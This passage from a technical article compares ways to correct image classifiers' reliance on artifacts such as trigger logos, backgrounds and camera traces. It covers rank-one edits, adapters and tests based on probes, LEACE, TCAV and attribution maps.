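The matrix $C$ limits how much the edit changes the layer's output on other images. Suppose $W = (1, 2)$, where the first weight is for the core feature and the second is for the artifact. The affected image gives $k^* = (1, 1)$ and its cleansed copy gives $(1, 0)$, so the output is 3 and should be 1. If the core feature is 1 or −1 equally often, and 1% of images have the artifact, $C$ has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal. The edit then gives $W' = (0.98, 0.02)$, which removes almost all of the artifact's weight and keeps almost all of the core feature's. Without $C$, the edit would give $(0, 1)$, which also produces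 the right output for the affected image but removes the core feature's weight entirely.

In this example, the protection weakens as the artifact becomes more common. When half of the images contain the artifact, a single edit gives $(0.33, 0.67)$. Adding pairs with other values of the core feature would partly correct this, but the method seems best suited to rare artifacts.

To choose a layer, Yang and colleagues gradually turn the affected image into its cleansed copy and measure how much each layer's activations contribute to the change in the output. Each layer's contributions add up to the same total, so the layers are comparable. Because the edit can act only along the direction $C^{-1}k^*$, Yang and colleagues then weight the contributions by that direction and select the layer with the largest result.

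Editing each layer separately in 12 networks showed that the method had picked the best layer to edit in four of five ResNet-18s, four of five ResNet-34s and one of two EfficientNet-B4s. The full procedure repeats the selection and edit until the two images give similar outputs or overall accuracy falls by more than a set amount, such as three points. Measuring that accuracy may take more computation than the edits, because it needs a forward pass for every test image.

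The next table compares the methods on ImageNet. The attack success rate and overall accuracy were measured on a backdoored network. The last two columns give accuracy on the affected class in another network, which had learned a pattern from correctly labelled images.

| Correction | Cleansed images | Attack success | Overall accuracy | Class, no pattern | Class, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
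| None | – | 87.2% | 69.1% | 81.3% | 91.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 21.9% | 68.4% | 64.6% | 75.0% |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 8.7% | 67.2% | 75.7% | 82.3% |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 8.1% | 65.4% | 8.3% | 10.9% |
| Rank-one edit, final layer | 1 | 3.0% | 67.9% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| Rank-one edit, selected layers | 1 | 1.6% | 66.8% | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| Rank-one edit, selected layers | 20 | 0.1% | 68.8% | 81.3% | 83.3% |

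P-ClArC has almost the smallest gap between the last two columns, but only because the network now hardly recognises the class, so the gap means little without the accuracy. The differences among the rank-one edits in those columns are also small, given that a single validation image accounts for two points.

One pair stopped most attacks but lowered overall accuracy by 2.3 points. With 20 pairs, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Results were similar with a different logo as the trigger, where the attack success rate was 6.2% after one pair and 1.7% after 20. Editing only the final layer left that rate at 15.2%, so the choice of layer mattered more for this logo.

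The edit also generalised across trigger positions. Yang and colleagues trained a network on triggers in several parts of the image and corrected it with one pair that had the trigger at the bottom right. The attack success rate fell from over 99% at each position to 6.4% at the bottom right and between 9.0% and 9.5% at three other positions.

The comparison partly favours the rank-one edit, because the fine-tuned networks could change only their last convolutional layer and A-ClArC normally uses far more than 20 images. On Waterbirds, where the artifact is the whole background, the edit raised worst-group accuracy only from 62.9% to 69.2% with ten image pairs. Group DRO reached 63.6% in the same comparison, whereas Sagawa and colleagues obtained 76.9% with default settings on a larger network. The training may therefore have been unfavourable to every method, but these results do not suggest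 that the edit can replace retraining for this kind of artifact.

Making a cleansed copy can take a lot of work. For the skin lesions, the researchers covered coloured patches by hand with skin from elsewhere in the image. A developer with a good insertion function can instead add the artifact to a clean image, which also gives a pair of images with and without the artifact.

### Low-rank adapters

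Low-rank adapters are a common way to fine-tune large models. They freeze a weight matrix $W$ and add the product of two thin matrices to it, giving $W + BA$, so that only $B$ and $A$ need training. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains 16,384 weights, or 1.6% of the matrix's 1,048,576.

Adapters mainly reduce memory use during training and save much less computation. About half of a normal backward pass computes gradients for weights that adapter training keeps frozen, and adapters avoid most of that half. The other half still has to run to carry the error signal to the adapters. A training step therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes instead of three. Ten epochs take the equivalent of 20 forward passes over the training set instead of 30, which is still ten times the computation needed to retrain the last layer on original and edited images. Adapters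 in the early layers also change the activations above them, so the developer can't store those activations and reuse them.

Adapters are also easy to remove, and a developer can keep a separate one for each artifact. A developer who combines several would need to test them together, because correcting one artifact can increase the model's reliance on another.

The rank-one edit gives indirect evidence that such a small change could work. It resembles an adapter of rank 1 in which $C^{-1}k^*$ determines $A$ in advance, and it corrected reliance on fixed patterns with very few images. But Yang and colleagues did not train an adapter for comparison, and a fixed pattern is an easy case. An adapter trained on inserted artifacts would also depend on the quality of the insertion function, as A-ClArC does. The most plausible use for an adapter is in a network that cannot be corrected by retraining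 the last layer alone, where it could change the lower layers with less memory than full fine-tuning needs.

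## Testing whether the representation still carries the artifact

A corrected network may predict the same class with and without the artifact even though its activations still indicate whether the artifact is present. Two tests of the network's internals, the distance between activations and the accuracy of a probe, show whether a layer encodes the artifact. Two others, TCAV and the attribution share, estimate whether the network uses it.

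### Distance between activations

The most direct test inserts the artifact into an image and measures how far the activations move, compared with the distance between unrelated images:

$$D = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varphi(h(x)) - \varphi(x) \rVert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varphi(x') - \varphi(x) \rVert}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are different images without the artifact, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many of them. Without the denominator, a correction that only halved every activation would seem to halve the artifact's effect.

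If $D$ is zero, the predictions cannot depend on the artifact, at least for the tested images and the artifact as $h$ inserts it. Values above zero are harder to interpret. In the two-activation model from the first section, let the core feature $a_1$ be 1 or −1 equally often. Two unrelated images are then 1 apart on average, and inserting the artifact also moves the activations by 1, so $D = 1$. But if the head has weights $(1, 0)$, the artifact doesn't change the score. Suppose instead that the artifact raises $a_2$ by only 0.05 and the head has weights $(1, 40)$. Then $D$ is 0.05, but the artifact adds 2 to the score, as much as changing the core feature from −1 to 1.

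### Training a probe

The usual probe, a classifier that looks for the artifact in a layer's activations, is logistic regression. It estimates the probability that the artifact is present as

$$\hat{p}(x) = \sigma\big(w^\top \varphi(x) + b\big)$$

To test a layer, a developer sets $T$ to 0 or 1 by a coin toss for each image, inserts the artifact if $T = 1$, and chooses the probe's $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-T\ln\hat{p} - (1-T)\ln(1-\hat{p})$. The result is the probe's accuracy on held-out images, where guessing gives 50%.

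As the two-activation model illustrates, high probe accuracy shows that the layer encodes the artifact, but not that the network uses it. After A-ClArC, a probe on the frozen layers cannot show any improvement, and a probe on the input to the last layer is usually more informative.

The probe also has to be new. In adversarial training, an encoder and a probe (the *adversary*) train together, and the encoder learns to make the adversary fail. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried this on networks that classify the sentiment of tweets, with the author's inferred race as the attribute to remove. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, which suggested complete success. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial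 training. Without adversarial training, a probe had reached 64.5%, so the method had removed only some of the information. One likely reason is that the encoder is trained only against the adversary's current weights, and it keeps changing while the adversary is still adapting to it.

### What a linear probe can miss

Chance-level probe accuracy can also be misleading, because the layer may still carry the artifact. Suppose a layer has two activations, $u$ and $v$. For each image, $u$ is 1 or −1 at random, and $v = u$ if the artifact is present and $v = -u$ if it is absent. Images with the artifact have activations $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, and images without it have $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$.

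Both groups average $(0, 0)$. With zero weights, the probe predicts 0.5 for every image, and the slope of its loss with respect to $w$ is a quarter of the difference between the two averages, which is zero. Because the loss is convex, no other weights give a lower loss. Yet the product $uv$ is 1 with the artifact and −1 without it. A later layer can separate the two groups with only two neurons, because $\max(0, u+v) + \max(0, -u-v)$ equals 2 with the artifact and 0 without it.

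*LEACE* (2023) shows that linear probes fail exactly when the two groups have the same mean activation. One direction follows from the convexity of the loss. Replacing a group's predictions with their average cannot increase the group's average loss, and for a linear probe, that average is the prediction at the group's mean activation. So if both groups have the same mean, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess.

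The paper turns this result into a correction, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a single artifact and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{w^\top(x-\mu)}{w^\top c}\,c, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}c$$

where $x$ now stands for the activations, $\mu$ is their mean and $c$ is the difference between the group averages. The formula measures the artifact with a separating vector, $w$, but removes it along the difference of means, $c$.

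The earlier example with activations $(s+d, d)$ shows why this helps. In that example, $c = (1, 0)$ and $w$ points along $(1, -1)$. If half of the images have the artifact and $d$ averages zero, then $\mu = (0.5, 0)$. An image with $d = 2$ has activations $(3, 2)$ with the artifact and $(2, 2)$ without it. LEACE turns both into $(2.5, 2)$, which removes the artifact and keeps the distractor. In the example with $u$ and $v$, however, $c$ is zero, so LEACE changes nothing.

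The guarantee therefore covers only linear classifiers, but the layers above the erased one are usually nonlinear. *LEACE* defends the linear approach by citing evidence that networks encode many features in linear subspaces. The guarantee is also exact only on the data used to determine $\mu$, $\Sigma$ and $c$. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe performing at chance on those images is no evidence about new ones.

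A developer should therefore also train a nonlinear probe, such as a network with one hidden layer. If it fails too, a larger probe or one trained on more data may still detect the artifact. Removing nonlinear traces is harder, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still calls it largely an open problem. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, claim protection against nonlinear probes and track how much useful information their method loses during erasure. The loss was smaller for more capable models, whose representations keep different features better separated. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) claims a guarantee if the erased activations are independent of the concept and a decoder can reconstruct the original activations from the erased ones and the concept together.

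### Probes that detect the class instead

On the original Waterbirds training images, a probe could predict the background with 95% accuracy from the type of bird alone, so high accuracy would not show that the representation carries the background itself. Tossing a coin to decide whether each image gets the artifact prevents this problem.

Correlations in the data can make a probe unreliable even when the artifact is easy to detect. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may give weight to the core feature even when the artifact's activations are enough for perfect accuracy. For example, suppose the activations of the core feature and the artifact are $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, 3)$ in images with the artifact, and $(-1, -1)$ or $(1, -3)$ in images without it. The second activation alone separates the two groups,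 and the nearest points lie 1 from the boundary. A probe with equal weights on both activations also classifies every image correctly, but its nearest points lie 1.41 from the boundary. An SVM maximizes this distance, so it gives the activations equal weights, and its accuracy does not reveal that half of the weight is on the core feature.

This error carries over to any method that removes the probe's direction. Kumar and colleagues started with a text classifier that did not use negation words, then repeatedly fitted a probe for negation and projected its direction out. Since the classifier did not use the concept, its accuracy should have stayed the same. Instead it fell to chance at every nonzero correlation they tried between negation and the label, and stayed above chance only when there was no correlation. A drop in accuracy after such a removal therefore does not prove that the network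 relied on the artifact. Stopping early is not safe either, because on artificial sentences, a classifier that had ignored the concept came to depend on it after some rounds of projection.

The coin toss requires an insertion function, and for a chest tube in an X-ray there may be none. The developer then has to probe ordinary images, in which the tube tends to accompany a certain diagnosis. He and colleagues calculate how well the class alone would predict the artifact. If $\beta$ is the share of images with the artifact that belong to the class, minus the same share among images without it, the class alone gives an AUC of

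$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\beta|}{2}$$

With shares of 90% and 30%, this is 0.80. A probe with an AUC above 0.80 must have found something in the activations besides the class. A lower AUC doesn't rule that out, so He and colleagues also test the probe within each class and average the results:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{cond}} = \frac{\sum_k n_{k1}n_{k0}\,\mathrm{AUC}_k}{\sum_k n_{k1}n_{k0}}$$

Here $n_{k1}$ and $n_{k0}$ are the numbers of images in class $k$ with and without the artifact. The difference can be extreme. If $u$ in the earlier example encodes the class, then $v$ alone identifies the artifact perfectly within each class, even though a linear probe on all the images finds nothing.

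They also prove that LEACE must leave such traces when the artifact correlates with the class. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average activations of two classes, and suppose the artifact does not change the average within either class. The average over all images with the artifact then differs from the average over all images without it by $\beta(m_1 - m_0)$, where $\beta$ is the difference in the first class's share between the two groups. LEACE makes this difference in averages zero. If the artifact correlates with the class, $\beta$ is not zero, so $m_1$ must equal $m_0$, and no linear classifier can tell the classes apart. LEACE must therefore either destroy the linear information about the class or leave the artifact linearly detectable within classes.

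He et al. tested this with four vision models on 85 pairs of portrait attributes, and the attribute remained detectable within classes after LEACE in all four. In chest X-rays, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a probe on all the images detected them less well than the diagnosis alone would have. Their modified version of LEACE, which equalises the averages within each class, preserved most of the linear accuracy on the main task that LEACE had lost.

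### TCAV

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how often a small step along the artifact's vector $v$ would raise the score of class $k$:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k = \frac{\text{number of images in } X \text{ with } \nabla g_k(\varphi(x))\cdot v > 0}{|X|}$$

where $X$ is a set of test images. Pahde and colleagues report the distance of this fraction from 0.5. A distance of 0 means that the step raises the score as often as it lowers it, which they read as a sign that the network is insensitive to the artifact.

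TCAV uses only the sign of each gradient, so the distance can overstate or understate the artifact's effect. If the artifact raises the score by a negligible amount in every image, TCAV is 1 and the distance reaches its maximum of 0.5. If it raises the score strongly in half of the images and lowers it strongly in the other half, the distance is 0. Even the ideal head with weights $(1, 0)$ gets a distance of 0.5, because its gradient along $v$ is always zero and TCAV counts only positive gradients. Counting a zero as half a positive would fix this last problem.

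Pahde and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 corrected with R-ClArC show how much TCAV can disagree with the network's behaviour. The table also gives the share of LRP relevance that falls on the artifact.

| Images and artifact | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, artifact inserted | Distance of TCAV from 0.5 | Relevance on artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, microscope circle | 87% | 60% | 0.07 | 42% |
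| Endoscopy, timestamp | 97% | 92% | 0.11 | 19% |
| Chest X-rays, brightness | 81% | 76% | 0.30 | – |

The network that lost the most accuracy had the best TCAV result. Comparing TCAV values across datasets is risky because the vectors and networks differ. Still, a value near 0.5 does not show that a correction has worked. TCAV also depends on the quality of $v$ and, like the RR-ClArC penalty, on gradients that describe only very small changes.

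### Attribution share

The attribution share is the fraction of relevance that falls inside a mask $M$ of the artifact:

$$A = \frac{\sum_{d \in M} |R_d|}{\sum_{d} |R_d|}$$

The denominator sums over all pixels, and the absolute values keep positive and negative relevance from cancelling. A mask that covers a tenth of the picture will usually contain some relevance even if the network does not use the artifact, so the share in the same region of clean images provides a baseline. The table has a gap for the change in brightness because there is no meaningful mask for it.

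In the table, the share is higher for the network that lost more accuracy. But in the timestamp experiment by Dreyer and colleagues, the correction with the lower share left the network less accurate on timestamped images. A network can also be retrained to produce harmless-looking maps.

Attribution maps can mislead even without manipulation. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks that verifiably relied on artifacts the researchers had chosen. They then tested attribution maps, concept vectors and rankings of influential training images. None was effective when the user did not know the artifact in advance, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some attribution maps also indicated reliance on an artifact that the network did not use. A related paper, *Explainer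 Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some kinds of explanation and proposes a common score for comparing them. Checking for a known artifact with a good mask is easier, but false alarms are still a problem.

### Traces of the camera

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested for camera information, an artifact that people cannot see. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, they trained linear probes on 47 image encoders to detect how a picture was processed (for example, the strength of its JPEG compression) and how it was taken (such as the make of the camera).

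A probe trained to identify the camera could rely on the subject of the picture instead, since people may photograph birds with particular lenses. The researchers therefore covered the central 95% of each picture, after which the encoders could no longer recognise its content. They also put each photographer's pictures entirely in either the training data or the test data. Guessing among the nine makes of camera would give 11% accuracy. Probes on every encoder trained to match images with text, such as CLIP, exceeded 20%, and some exceeded 30%. The pictures didn't need covering in the test for JPEG compression, where some probes exceeded 80% accuracy in distinguishing six levels.

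The traces also affected tasks that compare activations directly. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one picture from each pair as a query to find the other. One encoder found the match almost every time when the competing pictures came from a different type of camera than the query. Its success rate fell below 85% when they came from the same type.

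In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated why encoders learn traces of how an image was processed or captured. They recompressed ImageNet with 22 JPEG settings, assigned one setting to each class and varied how consistently the images followed it. When setting and class were uncorrelated, a probe on the trained ResNet-50 detected the compression only slightly better than chance. The probe's accuracy rose with the correlation, and so did the accuracy of probes for resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not manipulated. This supports their explanation that encoders learn such traces because the traces help predict labels or captions.

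A probe placed after the second of the network's five blocks detected the traces well in every network. In deeper blocks, the probe's accuracy fell in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet but kept rising in the one trained with a strong correlation. A successful probe in an early layer is therefore weak evidence of a problem.

Stojnić and colleagues tried two corrections on ordinary ImageNet. One added blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey during training. The other added a linear layer to the finished encoder and trained that layer against a probe for JPEG compression. They measured *distraction* as the difference, in percentage points, between nearest-neighbour classification accuracy when only the correct class shared the test image's compression and accuracy when only the other classes did. Camera distraction is the corresponding difference in the search for paired photographs.

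| Correction | Probe, JPEG (chance 17%) | Probe, camera make (chance 11%) | Ordinary accuracy | Distraction, JPEG | Distraction, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Stronger augmentation | 30.7% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Added linear layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Together, the corrections removed almost all of the distraction from JPEG compression, but the probe still detected the compression clearly better than chance, so a developer who looked only at the probe would underestimate the improvement. The linear layer was trained only on compression but also reduced sensitivity to the camera, the opposite of the Whac-A-Mole effect. This is probably because compression and the camera leave similar fine-grained traces in the pixels, while a background and a watermark have little in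 common.

The effect on other tasks was mixed. Stronger augmentation raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. The added layer also helped many existing encoders on such images, especially those most sensitive to camera traces, but it sometimes hurt less sensitive ones such as DINOv2. Ordinary accuracy fell by 1.7 points with both corrections, although Stojnić and colleagues describe their methods as preserving performance. They acknowledge that it is still an open question how much camera traces distort downstream tasks and benchmarks in general.

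### Whether leftover information matters

One view is that stable predictions are enough. Kumar and colleagues consider requirements on predictions better defined than requirements to remove information from the representation, and more relevant when the goal is a fair decision. Erasing information can also do harm, as their projections and the losses from LEACE show. Some of that information may be useful for other tasks. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks more sensitive to compression were better at recognising computer-generated images.

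An artifact left in the representation may still matter, because someone may later train a new head on it. Suppose the core feature agrees with 90% of the labels in a new task and the artifact with 95%. By the rule for independent clues, the new head gives the core feature a strength of 2.2 and the artifact 2.9, so it follows the artifact whenever the two disagree. Searching for similar images doesn't use a trained head that could learn to ignore the artifact, and the camera results show that this already causes errors.

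A probe shows only that a later head *could* use the artifact. A developer can test whether one would by freezing the corrected encoder, training a new head on data in which the artifact predicts the label, and measuring accuracy on the groups where the artifact predicts the wrong label. Zaazou and Thomas did this in their Waterbirds experiment when they trained new linear classifiers only on birds with matching backgrounds. The new classifiers relied on the background far less when the encoder had been trained to match activations across backgrounds than when it was the control, which had been trained on the same composites with class labels.

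This favours representation invariance for encoders that many people will reuse, at least for backgrounds. For a classifier that nobody will train further, the predictions matter more, and a successful probe is a reason to check the predictions on more images with the artifact inserted, not a failure in itself. Later fine-tuning of all the layers on data with the old correlation can undo either kind of invariance, so the developer has to repeat the tests afterwards.
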